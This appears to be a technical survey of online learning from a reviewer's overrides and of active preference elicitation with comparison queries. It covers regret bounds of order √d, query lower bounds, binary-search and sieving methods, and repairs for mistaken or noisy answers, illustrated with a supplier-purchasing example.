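AI systems did much of this work. A system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro found the main result of Cai and colleagues from a single prompt. Another, based on Gemini 4, found the proof of Gupta and colleagues, who also provide a computer-checked version. Sakaue obtained his main result in long discussions with GPT-6 Astra.

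| Result | Regret, up to a constant | Finite however many cases arrive? | Produces weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bärmann and colleagues, 2017 | √T | No | Yes |
| Besbes and colleagues, 2021 | d⁴ log T | No | Yes |
| Gollapudi and colleagues, thickened centroid | d log T | No | Yes |
| Gollapudi and colleagues, ellipsoid centre | d^(2d+2) | Yes | Yes |
| Dewasurendra, August 2026 | d | Yes | No |
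| Cai and colleagues, September 2026 | d | Yes | Yes |
| Sakaue, September 2026 | √d | Yes | No |
| Gupta and colleagues, October 2026 | √d | Yes | Yes |

For a short record, the constants in these limits matter more than their growth rates. The perceptron's limit of 2√K is lower than 12.75√d until about 41 overrides per criterion, or 406 overrides in total with ten criteria. It stays below the limit of Cai and colleagues for about 10,800 overrides, and below Sakaue's for about 11 trillion. These are worst-case guarantees, so they don't show which method would do best on a department's actual menus.

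### The revocable variable-metric algorithm

Cai and colleagues make every stretch of the metric permanent. Each stretch also increases the distance from ŵ to w* in that metric, so they have to keep each one small, which loses a factor of √d. Gupta and colleagues use much larger stretches but cancel each one when the estimate has moved far enough from where they made it.

The system keeps an estimate ŵ and a list of active stretches. Stretch i has a direction vᵢ, a strength γᵢ and a slab, which is a band of points around the place where ŵ was when the stretch began. The metric is

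H = I + the sum of γᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ over the active stretches,

where I is the identity matrix. When an override arrives with direction v, the system does the following:

1. It moves ŵ in the direction H⁻¹v for a "time" η = ρ/(3√d), where ρ is the greatest possible distance from the starting estimate to w*.
2. If ŵ reaches the edge of an active slab on the way, the system cancels that stretch, recomputes H and continues in the new direction for the remaining time.
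3. At the end of the move, it computes s² = v·H⁻¹v and adds a stretch along v with strength γ = 1/(8s²). The new slab contains every point within 4ηs² of the new ŵ, measured along v.

In the purchasing example, the system can start from equal weights. The farthest corner of the weight triangle is 0.816 away, so η is 0.157. The reviewer's override of A with B has direction (−0.78, 0.59, −0.20) and moves the estimate to about (0.21, 0.43, 0.30). Under these weights, supplier D scores 0.53 in the next case and supplier C scores 0.48, so the system recommends D and the reviewer accepts. Using the centroid of the version space, the system had recommended C. Unlike that method, this algorithm keeps no version space and never rules out any weights, but one example can't show which method is better.

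The proof tracks the squared distance from ŵ to w*, measured with H. This distance starts at no more than ρ² and cannot become negative. Three kinds of event change it:

- Moving ŵ changes it by at most −2ηr + η²s², where r is the loss in that round.
- Adding a stretch increases it by γ((w* − ŵ)·v)², with ŵ at its new position.
- Cancelling the stretch later, when the estimate has reached a point q, reduces it by γ((w* − q)·v)².

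The r² terms in the increase and the later reduction cancel. The remainder depends on how far the estimate has moved along v in between, which is exactly 4ηs² because cancellation happens at the slab's edge. The part that depends on r is then at most 2 × γ × 4ηs² × r = ηr. The rest is at most −η²s², which offsets the effect of the move. So if the system eventually cancels a round's stretch, that round reduces the squared distance by at least ηr overall.

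A stretch that the system never cancels may leave up to (9/8)η²s² unpaid. To limit the sum of these amounts, Gupta and colleagues consider the metric built from those stretches alone. The trace of its inverse, the sum of the diagonal entries, starts at d and stays positive, and each such stretch lowers it by at least s²/9. The s² terms therefore add up to at most 9d. Putting everything together,

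η × (total loss) ≤ ρ² + (9/8)η² × 9d = (17/8)ρ²,

so the total loss in the game is at most (51/8)ρ√d. In the unit ball ρ is 1, and doubling gives the limit of 12.75√d on the regret.

Without cancellation, the algorithm could stall. If every override pointed in the same direction, each stretch would make the next step 8/9 as long as the last, so the steps together would cover at most 9η, or 3ρ/√d. With ten or more criteria, the estimate might never reach w*, and the system would lose a similar amount in every round.

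The computation takes about d² + Td operations per case on average, which grows with the length of the record but is trivial for a purchasing department. It remains open whether a method can achieve order √d with work per case that doesn't depend on T.

### Why no method can do better than √d

Sakaue adapts an earlier construction to prove that order √d is the best possible. A fair coin flip sets each true weight to 1/√d or −1/√d, so w* has length 1. In case i, for i from 1 to d, the menu has two options. One scores 1 on criterion i, the other scores −1 on it, and both score 0 on every other criterion.

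The better option depends only on the sign of weight i, and earlier cases contain no information about that sign, so any system is wrong half the time. A wrong recommendation falls short of the better option by 2/√d, which makes the expected shortfall 1/√d per case and √d over d cases. Because this is an average over all patterns of signs, at least one fixed pattern gives a total shortfall of √d or more.

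This proof uses negative weights, but requiring non-negative weights doesn't help much. The criteria can be grouped into pairs, with one criterion in each pair, chosen at random, given a weight of √(2/d) and the other zero. Each pair gives one case, a choice between an option that scores 1 on the first criterion and one that scores 1 on the second. The same calculation over these d/2 cases gives an expected regret of √(d/8), about 0.35√d.

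More detailed feedback would not remove the loss either, because the system would still have to guess before it had any evidence. Cai and colleagues show that the lower limit on loss in the game stays the same even if the system learns the exact size of its loss after each round.

The lower limit depends on how many dimensions the menus test. If the differences between chosen and recommended options span only k dimensions, a variant of the algorithm of Cai and colleagues keeps the regret below 84k, and it does not need k as an input. A department whose menus never test some trade-offs can therefore learn to recommend with less regret.

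### What a finite total leaves open

The number of overrides can be unlimited even when the total shortfall is limited. For example, an endless series of shortfalls of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. A reviewer who can detect very small differences might keep overriding the system indefinitely, each time for a smaller gain. Sakaue notes that his theorem does not imply a finite number of suboptimal recommendations.

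A finite total also doesn't determine when the losses will occur. In the construction that proves the √d limit, one could insert a thousand easy cases before each informative one without changing the regret. If a department has seen no overrides for a year, the system may have learned the reviewer's preferences, or that year's menus may have tested nothing new.

Nor does the estimate have to approach w*, since a system can have zero regret with any weights that lead to the same choices.

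### When the mistakes themselves run out

The perceptron makes a finite number of mistakes if the reviewer's choice always wins by some minimum amount. Suppose some weight vector of length at most 1 scores the reviewer's choice at least μ above every other option in every case. Each override then adds at least μ to the dot product of that vector and the perceptron's weights, so after K overrides the product is at least Kμ. The product can't exceed the length of the perceptron's weights, which is at most L√K if no two options on a menu are more than L apart. Kμ is therefore at most L√K, which means K is at most (L/μ)².

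Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, shows that such a margin always exists when the scores are whole numbers within a fixed range and every menu has a unique best option. Options can then differ in only finitely many ways, so the winning margin cannot become arbitrarily small. He proves finite limits on the number of mistakes that several standard learning methods make.

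The limits on mistakes can be very large because the guaranteed margin may shrink exponentially with the number of criteria. Suppose the purchasing department scores three criteria in whole numbers from 0 to 10. Kitaoka's general formula guarantees a margin of only 1/2,400, and his limit for the online Newton step, an efficient method, is then about 4.2 million mistakes. The actual margin may be much larger. If the true weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, every option's value is a multiple of 0.1, so a unique best option wins by at least 0.1. The limit then falls to about 9,600 mistakes, which is still more overrides than most departments will ever record.

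Oki and Sakaue obtain much smaller numbers for menus that are M-convex. Here an option is a bundle of items, and each weight is the value of one item. A menu is M-convex if, for any two bundles on it and any item the first has more of, there is some item the second has more of such that exchanging one unit of each between the bundles gives two bundles that are also on the menu. For example, the menu of all ways to fund exactly four of the projects that have applied is M-convex. Menus of suppliers scored on quality, saving and speed generally aren't.

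On an M-convex menu, a bundle is best exactly when no single swap improves it. The best choice therefore depends only on how the reviewer ranks the items, and each override reveals the previously unknown order of at least one pair. Ten projects form 45 pairs, so the reviewer can override the system at most 45 times.

A centroid rule does better. The system uses the centroid of all the values between 0 and 1 that fit the known orderings, and by Grünbaum's theorem each override removes at least 1/e of the volume. The region always contains every set of values that ranks the items as the reviewer does, and this is a share 1/d! of the original volume. The number of overrides is therefore at most

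ln(d!) / 0.459,

which is of order d log d and allows at most 32 overrides for ten projects. Oki and Sakaue also prove a lower limit of order d on the regret. It doesn't conflict with the √d result because they let each case cost up to a fixed amount however many items there are, while in the unit ball the weights must become smaller as d grows.

### Reviewers who choose something better but not best

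Many reviewers stop looking once they find a clear improvement. Shivaswamy and Joachims call learning from such improvements coactive learning. They describe the quality of the reviewer's choice with a number α between 0 and 1:

(value of choice − value of recommendation) ≥ α × (value of best option − value of recommendation).

The three suppliers on the purchasing menu are worth 0.55, 0.59 and 0.60. A reviewer who replaces the worst with the middle one gains 0.04 of a possible 0.05, so α is 0.8. The system does not need the value of α.

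The perceptron proof limits the shortfall measured against the reviewer's actual choices. To limit the shortfall against the best options, divide by α:

regret against the best options ≤ (2√T + S)/α,

where S is the total amount by which individual choices miss the inequality above.

Shivaswamy and Joachims also tested whether ordinary user behaviour provides real improvements. They used data from 16 students who answered ten questions with Google, and moved each student's clicked results to the top of the original ranking. Five human assessors judged the new ranking better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the clicks had not changed the ranking. The pattern held even for students who had unknowingly received the results in reverse order. Clicks are a much weaker signal than deliberate overrides, so this result is encouraging for override records,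 although the study was small and covered only web search.

No algorithm can improve on order √T in general. The proof introduces a new criterion in every case, so d equals T and this limit agrees with the √d limit.

Gollapudi and colleagues have a more troubling result for the case where the system shows a short list and the reviewer picks something at least as good as everything on it, but not necessarily the best option on the menu. If the list contains only the recommendation, the reviewer can accept it every time and the system learns nothing. Even with two options on the list, in some problems every algorithm has regret exponential in d, or proportional to T if T is smaller. The menus in these problems contain exponentially many options, including a reasonably good one that everyone knows about. A reviewer who keeps choosing it reveals nothing about which option is best.

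Yet Cai and colleagues point out that their guarantee holds for a reviewer who doesn't optimize, and so does the √d limit. Both results are correct because they measure regret differently. The √d limit applies to the shortfall against what the reviewer chose, and the exponential limit applies to the shortfall against the best option on the menu. If the system recommends the familiar option and the reviewer accepts it, the first shortfall is zero, but the second may be large in every case.

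The two measures stay close if the reviewer reliably finds a share α of the available improvement. Combined with the result of Gupta and colleagues, this condition limits the regret against the best options to 12.75√d/α, however many cases arrive. But the condition also applies to acceptances, and a reviewer who accepts a recommendation when something better is available has found none of the improvement. The anchored reviewer described earlier, who overrides only for a gain of at least 0.06, would accept the supplier worth 0.55 every time. After a hundred such menus, the regret would be zero against the reviewer's choices and 5 against the best options.

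A longer list can reduce this problem. Gollapudi and colleagues add k randomly chosen options to the recommendation and use the reviewer's choice as before. If the menu has n options, the list includes the best one with probability at least k/n. When it does, a reviewer who compares everything on the list will choose that option or one equally good. With the algorithm of Gupta and colleagues, this keeps the expected regret against the best options below 12.75√d × n/k. With 20 suppliers and four random additions, this limit is five times what it would be for a reviewer who always finds the best option. The reviewer has to compare five suppliers in every case, and the guarantee fails if they accept the recommendation without looking at the others.

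## Choosing comparisons to ask, and how many are needed

Overrides cannot settle a trade-off that never appears in the menus, however many accumulate. If every supplier delivers in five days, for example, even an unlimited record of overrides fixes the ratio of the saving weight to the quality weight at 2.5 but leaves the weight on speed unknown. A single comparison query can narrow the range for that weight. The system describes two invented suppliers of equal quality, one with 0.3 more saving and the other with 0.3 more speed. The reviewer prefers the first, so speed matters less than saving, and its weight is at most 0.42.

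The linear program that detects redundant overrides can also test whether asking questions is worthwhile. If all the remaining sets of weights rank each pair of options on recent menus the same way, similar cases will add nothing. A department can then stop if it only wants good recommendations on such menus, but it has to ask questions if it wants to publish the weights or expects a new kind of supplier.

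### The fewest questions that could be enough

However cleverly a system chooses its queries, reaching a weight error of ε takes a number of them of order d log(1/ε) in the worst case. Zilberstein and colleagues prove this by counting weight vectors and answers:

1. Collect as many weight vectors as possible such that any two are more than 2ε apart. No single estimate can be within ε of two of them. Since the weights sum to 1, only d − 1 of them vary freely, and the collection can contain at least c(1/ε)^(d−1) vectors, where c does not depend on ε.
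2. A query has at most three answers: the first option, the second, or a tie. Q queries therefore have at most 3^Q possible sequences of answers.
3. If there are fewer sequences than weight vectors, two of the vectors produce the same answers. The system then returns the same estimate for both, and it is wrong by more than ε for at least one.

So 3^Q must be at least c(1/ε)^(d−1), which makes Q at least of order d log(1/ε).

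With six criteria and ε = 0.05, setting c to 1 gives 20⁵, or 3.2 million, weight vectors. Telling them apart takes at least 14 queries if each query has three possible answers, including a tie. But exact ties almost never happen, and with only two possible answers the minimum rises to 22 queries.

The constant c also matters, and comparing volumes gives a more careful figure. If all weight vectors have length 1, the region within 0.05 of one estimate covers about 1/295,000 of the possibilities, so the system needs at least 19 two-way queries. If the weights instead sum to 1, a distance of 0.05 is a looser requirement, so the region covers about 1/12,400 of the possibilities and the minimum is 14 queries. A claim about the number of queries therefore means little unless it gives the scale on which the error is measured. All these figures assume that every answer is correct and splits the possibilities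 evenly.

The same counting applies to ordinary cases. A menu of 20 options has 20 possible responses, so five cases could in principle distinguish 295,000 regions. That would require all 20 responses to be about equally likely, but the reviewer of a good system usually accepts the recommendation.

### Generalized binary search

Generalized binary search starts with N candidate weight vectors, chooses the question that divides them most evenly, deletes those inconsistent with the answer, and repeats. It would take log₂N questions if each one halved the list, but such a question may not exist. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) gives two conditions under which the search still needs only a constant times log N questions.

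The first condition concerns balance. If the two answers are written as +1 and −1, the coherence parameter c* is zero when some way of drawing questions at random makes every candidate's average answer zero. Comparison queries always satisfy this, because swapping the two options reverses every candidate's answer, so choosing their order by coin flip makes every average zero.

The second condition is that the problem is k-neighborly, which means that a chain of k-neighbours connects any two questions. Two questions are k-neighbours if at most k candidates answer them differently. If most candidates answer +1 to a question, most answer −1 when its options are swapped, so the majority must change somewhere along the chain between the two versions. Because at most k candidates change their answers at each link, some question on the chain splits the candidates almost evenly, unless only a few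 candidates remain.

Nowak's theorem says that each question leaves at most a fraction

λ = max((1 + c*)/2, (k + 1)/(k + 2))

of the candidates. If the system can invent options with any score differences, it can change the question gradually enough that one candidate switches at a time, so k is 1 and λ is 2/3. For 3.2 million candidates, the search then needs at most 37 questions, compared with 22 if every split were perfect.

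With a fixed pool of real suppliers, the gaps between questions may be much larger. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) describes several problems in which k grows at least as fast as √N. If k equals √N, Nowak's limit for 3.2 million candidates would be about 27,000 questions. The search may need far fewer, but the theorem no longer gives a useful guarantee.

Running the search exactly is also impractical, because the number of distinct questions grows like N^d. *Geometry-Aware Active Learning of Pattern Rankings via Choquet-Based Aggregation* (Opran and Loudni, 2025) instead uses a geometric method to search a fixed pool of items for a pair whose cutting plane passes close to the centre of the version space. If no plane cuts the largest ball that fits inside the version space, the search returns no question. For a purchasing department, that would be a sign that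 comparing real suppliers can reveal little more and that further questions need hypothetical ones.

### Halving one range at a time

If the system can invent options freely, it does not need a list of candidates. Ge and colleagues set up d − 1 perpendicular axes on the set of possible weight vectors and run a binary search along each, a method that Zilberstein and colleagues call attribute-wise binary search. Each question's cutting plane crosses the middle of the remaining range, so the answer removes half of it. The search moves to the next axis when the length of the range is at most 2ε/√(d − 1). At the end, w* lies in a box whose corners are at most ε from its centre, so the centre estimates w* to within ε. The total number of questions is of order d log(d/ε), close to the lower bound.

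With three criteria, one axis can follow the weight on saving, and the other the difference between the weights on quality and speed. After the two overrides in the running example, the weight on saving is between 0.25 and 0.71, with its midpoint at 0.48. Because the weights sum to 1, a score difference of δ = (−0.48, 0.52, −0.48) gives w·δ = w2 − 0.48, which is exactly the cut required. The system could offer these two suppliers:

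| Supplier | Quality | Saving | Speed | Value under true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| G | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.48 |

The reviewer prefers F, so the weight on saving is between 0.48 and 0.71. The next two questions split the range at 0.60 and then at 0.54. Both answers indicate a weight below the split, which narrows the range to between 0.48 and 0.54, around the true weight of 0.5.

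With six criteria and ε = 0.05, each range starts no longer than 1.41 and must shrink to 0.045. That takes five halvings on each of five axes, or 25 questions. This guarantee applies to weights that sum to 1, for which the lower bound was 14 questions. Guaranteeing the same error between vectors of length 1 requires narrower ranges and 35 questions, compared with a lower bound of 19.

### Answers that follow from other answers

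A question is wasted if its answer can be inferred from earlier answers. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) studies how many questions a learner can avoid by making such inferences. The learner has a list of n items, such as restaurants, and must work out which ones a person likes. She likes a restaurant if a weighted sum of its scores exceeds some threshold. The learner can ask whether she likes a particular restaurant, or which of two she likes more.

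With two criteria, a learner that uses only questions of the first kind must, in the worst case, ask about essentially every restaurant. Adding comparisons reduces the number of questions to order log n. In each round, the learner picks 30 restaurants at random, asks about each, and uses comparisons to find q, the one she likes least among those she likes. If she also likes p and r, then p − q and r − q each have non-negative value. Any restaurant that can be reached from q by adding positive multiples of these two differences must be at least as good as q, so she likes it too. The same reasoning works in reverse for restaurants she dislikes. Each round takes at most 60 questions and has at least an even chance of settling half of the remaining restaurants.

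Kane and colleagues define the inference dimension as the smallest k such that, among any k items, the answer for at least one follows from answers about the others. Finding the answers for n items takes at most on the order of k log k log n questions. With three or more criteria, k can be unlimited, and some sets of n items require on the order of n questions even with comparisons. This cannot happen if the scores have a limited number of digits, as supplier scores usually do, or if no item is too close to the threshold. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) shows that comparisons also greatly reduce the number of questions when the items come from a reasonably well-behaved random distribution.

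### Cutting first, then sieving

The hybrid algorithm of Zilberstein and colleagues combines cutting planes with this kind of inference. It starts with up to 30 questions that cut the version space through its analytic centre. To design each question, the system scales the centre to length 1 and finds the perpendicular direction in which the existing constraints restrict it least. It then moves a short distance each way along that direction and rescales the two results to length 1, which gives two options that are about 0.3 apart and have the same value under the current estimate.

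These cuts shrink the version space quickly at first, but progress can stall when very high precision is required. The first phase also has no advance limit on the number of questions. The second phase provides one by adapting a method from *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (2025). Among all criteria vectors of length 1, the reviewer's favourite has its scores in the same proportions as w*, so finding that vector also finds the weights.

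The system makes a finite list of profiles, spaced so that every possible profile of length 1 is within ε/√2 of one on the list. With six criteria and ε = 0.05, the list has millions of entries. Sieving then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a small random sample of profiles, add the current favourite, and sort them by asking the reviewer to compare pairs.
2. Make the top profile, y, the new favourite.
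3. Remove every profile that, according to this order, cannot beat y by more than a tiny margin.

When only a few profiles remain, the reviewer compares them directly.

The third step uses the envelope of the order. If the reviewer ranks x1 above x2 and x2 above x3, then x1 − x2 and x2 − x3 both have non-negative value, and so does any sum of positive multiples of them. The envelope is the set of all such sums, and it contains every comparison whose answer follows from the order.

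For example, suppose the reviewer ranks three suppliers from the first menu, with the one at (0.3, 0.6, 0.8) first, B second and A third. Another supplier, at (0.78, 0.38, 0.70), has much higher quality than the first-ranked one. Subtracting the new supplier's scores from the first-ranked supplier's gives (−0.48, 0.22, 0.10), which equals B − A plus 0.4 times the first-ranked supplier's scores minus B's. The new supplier therefore cannot be better than the first-ranked one, and the system can remove it without asking.

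The conic dimension measures how long a ranking can get before such inferences become unavoidable. It is the length of the longest sequence of options in which no option's comparison with the first follows from the order of those before it. Suppose this length is k, and we sample each of N profiles with probability 2k/N. We then go through the profiles from best to worst. If a profile's comparison with the top one is still undetermined when we reach it, sampling that profile would add a member to such a sequence, which can happen at most k times. The expected number of undetermined profiles multiplied by 2k/N is therefore at most k, so on average at least half of the profiles can be removed in each round.

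For the finely spaced list, an approximate version of the conic dimension is of order d log(1/ε), and so is the number of rounds. Sorting the samples adds a further logarithm, so the expected number of questions is at most of order

d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)),

plus the 30 from the first phase. With six criteria and ε = 0.05, this expression is about 930 before any constant, so the guarantee is much weaker than that of attribute-wise search.

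The hybrid does better in practice because the first phase leaves few profiles to sieve. The system takes the profile closest in direction to the analytic centre as its first favourite. It then removes every profile that scores no higher than that favourite under every weight vector in the version space, and repeats this test after each sort with the new constraints included. Each test is a small linear program that requires no question to the reviewer, and millions of them take seconds.

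### Tests with simulated reviewers

Zilberstein and colleagues compared six methods on problems with six criteria. For each target error, they drew 20 random weight vectors, simulated a reviewer with each, and allowed up to 250 queries. They measured error between vectors of length 1.

| Method | Queries needed when every answer is correct |
|---|---|
| Random pairs | Target not reached within 250 |
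| Sieving alone | More than 100 for small target errors |
| Analytic-centre cuts alone | Up to about 50 |
| Minimax regret | More than the hybrid |
| Attribute-wise search | Nearly the same as the hybrid |
| Hybrid | Fewer than every method except attribute-wise search |

The poor result for random pairs shows how much the choice of questions matters. It also suggests that a record of ordinary cases, where nobody designed the sets of options, could take a long time to reach the same accuracy.

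In a second experiment, they fixed the target error at 0.05 and added a random error to each comparison of values. Attribute-wise search lost the most accuracy as the noise increased, probably because it treats every answer as exact and never returns to a half it has discarded. The hybrid's error was 30% lower, which was a major reason they chose it for their study with people. Its constraints allow for small mistakes, and its sieve limits how many multiples of a difference an inference may use, because each multiple also multiplies the error.

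The hybrid's error is lower, but it may still be large. Its weight error stayed below 0.35 when the noise could change a comparison by up to 0.1. If all weight vectors with six criteria are equally likely, guessing equal weights without asking anything gives an average error of about 0.65, so with this much noise the questions may remove only about half of the initial error. The experiment also probably makes every method look more accurate than it would be in practice, because the simulated reviewers never got tired and their noise had a fixed maximum.

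### What the questions cost the reviewer

Invented options can be hard to judge. Kane and colleagues cite 1992 experiments by Lang and Baum in which a learner free to ask about arbitrary examples performed poorly in practice, perhaps because some examples made no sense to the people answering. Asking about a supplier that is cheap, fast and excellent may help narrow the version space, but a purchasing reviewer may not believe such a supplier exists. Ge and colleagues acknowledge the objection but point to evidence from text classification that artificial examples can be informative. The hybrid reduces the problem by avoiding extreme profiles, such as one that scores on a single criterion.

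Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning*, choose their questions from a pool of options prepared in advance. The options are real solutions or slightly relaxed ones, such as a sensible delivery route that visits too few stops. The system groups them by their scores, picks two groups at random, and takes from each an option that looks good or whose value varies across several estimates of the weights. Drawing from separate groups avoids pairs so similar that the reviewer has no preference. However, the pool may not contain the trade-off needed to determine the weights.

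Near-ties are a more basic difficulty, because the most informative questions are the hardest for people to answer. A question that cuts through the middle of the version space compares two options that the current estimate values equally. The more accurate the estimate, the closer those options are in value to the reviewer. In the hybrid's first phase, the options are 0.3 apart. Once the weight error falls to 0.05, their values differ by at most 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, on a scale where the best possible profile is worth 1. With random errors of up to 0.1, the simulated reviewer answers such a question correctly at most 58% of the time.

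Larger score differences help, since doubling all of them doubles the gap in value between the two options without changing which weights favor each one. But scores have limits, and a reviewer may find it harder to weigh several large differences at once.

A "too close to call" button lets the reviewer avoid guessing, and the answer can still be useful. Defresne and colleagues discard this answer and ask a new question. Zilberstein and colleagues treat it as two inequalities that limit the difference between the options' values to a set tolerance in either direction. With a tolerance of 0.01 and options 0.3 apart, this places the weights within about 0.03 of the cutting plane, which can be more informative than a clear preference. This method is safe only if the reviewer uses the button for real near-ties, and not for confusing or tedious questions.

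Reviewers also have limited patience. Surveys of this kind usually ask about ten questions to avoid tiring people, according to *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020). Ten two-way answers can distinguish at most 1,024 regions of possible weights, so by the volume count used earlier, no method that asks ten questions about six criteria can guarantee a weight error below about 0.155. In the study with people, the hybrid took about 40 questions on average, and participants who gave up did so after an average of 8.3.

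With so few questions, it makes sense to aim for a good recommendation rather than accurate weights. Vayanos and colleagues choose the questions that most improve the worst-case result of the final recommendation, assuming the answers are as unhelpful as possible. They recommend adapting each question to the earlier answers whenever feasible. A fixed list is useful when no computer is available or when the department wants to compare several reviewers' answers.

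A purchasing reviewer comes back every week, unlike a survey respondent, so the system could add one question to each review and stop when the remaining uncertainty no longer matters. At that rate, the 35 questions that attribute-wise search may need for six criteria would take eight months, and the reviewer's preferences could change in the meantime.

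## Handling mistakes, inconsistency and changing judgement

A single mistaken override can permanently remove the true weights from the version space.

Suppose that after the first two overrides in the purchasing example, the next menu contains J = (0.3, 0.7, 0.5) and K = (0.7, 0.3, 0.5). Under the centroid of the version space, J is worth 0.58 and K 0.42, so the system recommends J. The reviewer picks K, which is a slip because J is worth 0.56 and K 0.44 under the true weights. The slip gives δ = (0.4, −0.4, 0), which requires quality to weigh at least as much as saving. But the first override requires saving to weigh at least a third more than quality. No permitted weights satisfy both, so the version space is empty.

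An empty version space at least shows the analyst that something is wrong. If the reviewer had never overridden A, the slip would have been consistent with the one remaining override, and the system would have excluded the true weights with no sign of an error.

### Repairing a contradictory record

One repair gives each override a slack variable sj, the amount by which the weights may violate it, and makes the total as small as possible:

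minimise s1 + … + sk, subject to w·δj ≥ −sj and sj ≥ 0 for every override j,

with the weights non-negative and summing to 1 as before. This is still a linear program. In the example, it blames the wrong override.

| Override rejected | Best weights | Total slack |
|---|---|---|
| The first, B over A (correct) | (0.385, 0.385, 0.231) | 0.0615 |
| The third, K over J (the slip) | (0.289, 0.467, 0.244) | 0.0711 |

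The program chooses the first row because its penalty is lower, although the weights in the second row are about twice as close to the true ones. Scaling every δ to length 1 still leaves the first row with the lower penalty, 0.121 against 0.126. Counting rejected overrides instead gives a tie, because each explanation rejects one. If the reviewer had made the first override twice, in separate cases, the penalty for rejecting both would be 0.123 and the program would reject the slip. The slack method therefore needs enough correct overrides to outweigh each mistake, and a short record may not contain enough.

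*Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) uses a related penalty, the suboptimality loss. It measures how much worse the reviewer's choice is than the best option on the menu, under the weights being tested. With two options, it equals the slack. With more, using it assumes that the reviewer chose the best option on the menu, so a reviewer who settles for an improvement over the automated choice incurs a penalty even under the true weights.

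A tolerance margin replaces w·δ ≥ 0 with w·δ ≥ −m for every override. The smallest margin that makes the example consistent is 0.032. At that margin only one set of weights fits, (0.366, 0.446, 0.188), and it is not the true one. Keeping the true weights requires a margin of 0.12, the full size of the slip, which leaves 36% of the weight triangle, more than the 32% that remained after the first override alone. A margin suits a reviewer who is slightly imprecise and never wrong by more than a known amount. It works poorly for lapses of attention, which can be any size.

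The system can also repeat the question. If the reviewer errs 20% of the time, the majority of three answers is wrong 10% of the time and the majority of five 6% of the time. This calculation assumes independent errors, so repetition doesn't help if the reviewer remembers the previous answer or misunderstands the question in the same way each time.

The fourth repair never excludes any weights outright. It starts with a prior probability for each weight vector and multiplies it by the probability of each choice under the logistic model:

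P(w | record) ∝ P(w) × the product over all overrides of 1 / (1 + e^(−β w·δj)).

If all weights are equally likely at the start and β is 10, the average weights after the first two overrides are about (0.19, 0.39, 0.42). The slip moves them to (0.27, 0.27, 0.46), which is further from the true weights than equal weights are. Three choices by such a noisy reviewer contain little information, and no repair can add more. But the estimate can recover because the true weights still have nonzero probability. If the system repeats the question and the reviewer picks J, the average moves to (0.21, 0.33, 0.46).

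The Bayesian repair depends on β. With β = 50, the slip has a probability of only 0.25% under the true weights, and given the record, those weights are about six times less likely than the weights with the least slack. As β grows, the most probable weights approach the least-slack weights, so the slack method is a limiting case of the Bayesian one. A simple safeguard is to allow for a small chance that the reviewer answers at random. Setting this chance to 5% makes the true weights slightly more likely than the least-slack weights, even with β = 50.

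### Binary search with wrong answers

Generalized binary search, described earlier, deletes every candidate weight vector that conflicts with an answer, so one wrong answer deletes the right candidate. Nowak's work on the method includes a version that tolerates noise by reducing a candidate's probability instead:

1. Give all N candidates equal probability.
2. Ask the question for which the candidates predicting each answer have total probability closest to one half.
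3. Multiply the probability of each candidate that predicted the answer by 1 − q, and of each other candidate by q, where q is an assumed error rate below one half. Rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.
4. Repeat, and finally return the most probable candidate.

With an assumed error rate of q = 0.2, a wrong answer makes the true weights four times less likely relative to a rival candidate that predicted it. The next correct answer that separates the two cancels this loss. If the real error rate is below q and the system can invent options freely, the probability of returning the wrong candidate falls exponentially with the number of questions. So for a fixed error rate, the number of questions needed still grows only like log N, where N is the number of candidates.

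Unreliable answers mean the system has to ask many more questions, though. An answer that is wrong 20% of the time conveys at most 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for a reliable one. Identifying one of the 3.2 million candidates in the earlier six-criterion example then takes at least about 78 questions on average, instead of 22. Repeating each question takes even more. To be 95% sure that all 25 answers in attribute-wise search are right, the system would have to ask each question 19 times, or 475 questions in total.

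A fixed error rate is the doubtful assumption here, because the most informative questions compare options that are nearly tied. If two options are 0.015 apart and β is 10, the logistic model predicts an error 46% of the time. An assumed error rate of 20% would then be far too low, and the search would narrow the range of plausible weights too quickly.

### What errors cost in the long run

The theoretical guarantees depend on how one measures the reviewer's errors: by their number, their total size or their frequency.

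Oki and Sakaue let C be the number of times the reviewer fails to choose the best option. They assume the menus are M-convex, such as the set of all ways to fund exactly four projects. The system builds a graph with one node per project. If the reviewer funds project i when the menu allowed swapping it for project j, the system adds an arrow from i to j, meaning that i is worth more than j.

A cycle in this graph is a contradiction. Suppose a reviewer prefers project 1 to project 2 and project 2 to project 3, but once funds 3 instead of 2 by mistake. This adds a wrong arrow from 3 to 2, which doesn't yet contradict any other arrow. If the next menu offers only 1 and 2, the system may still correctly recommend 1. When the reviewer later funds 2 instead of 3, the new arrow completes a cycle. The cycle doesn't show which arrow is wrong, so the system deletes all the arrows and starts again.

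A cycle can occur only if the reviewer has made at least one mistake since the last restart, so there are at most C restarts. The earlier volume argument applies between restarts, which gives a regret of order (C + 1)d log d. With ten projects and three mistakes, the reviewer can override the system at most 131 times, compared with 32 if there are no mistakes. The system does not need C as an input, but all the projects must have different values, because two equally good projects can produce a cycle without any mistake.

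For arbitrary menus, the guarantee depends on D, the total value that the reviewer loses by not choosing the best options. The slip in the running example adds 0.12 to D. A reviewer who chooses something 0.01 below the best in each of 1,000 cases has C = 1,000 but D = 10, so D is the better measure when errors are frequent and small. In November 2026, Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, proved that the regret against the reviewer's observed choices can be kept to

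O(√d + d^(1/4)√D),

without knowing D. With no errors, this reduces to the √d limit of Gupta and colleagues, whose method of cancelling old stretches Sakaue extends. The earlier bound of Sakaue and colleagues was of order d log T + √(D d log T), which grows with the number of cases even if the reviewer never errs.

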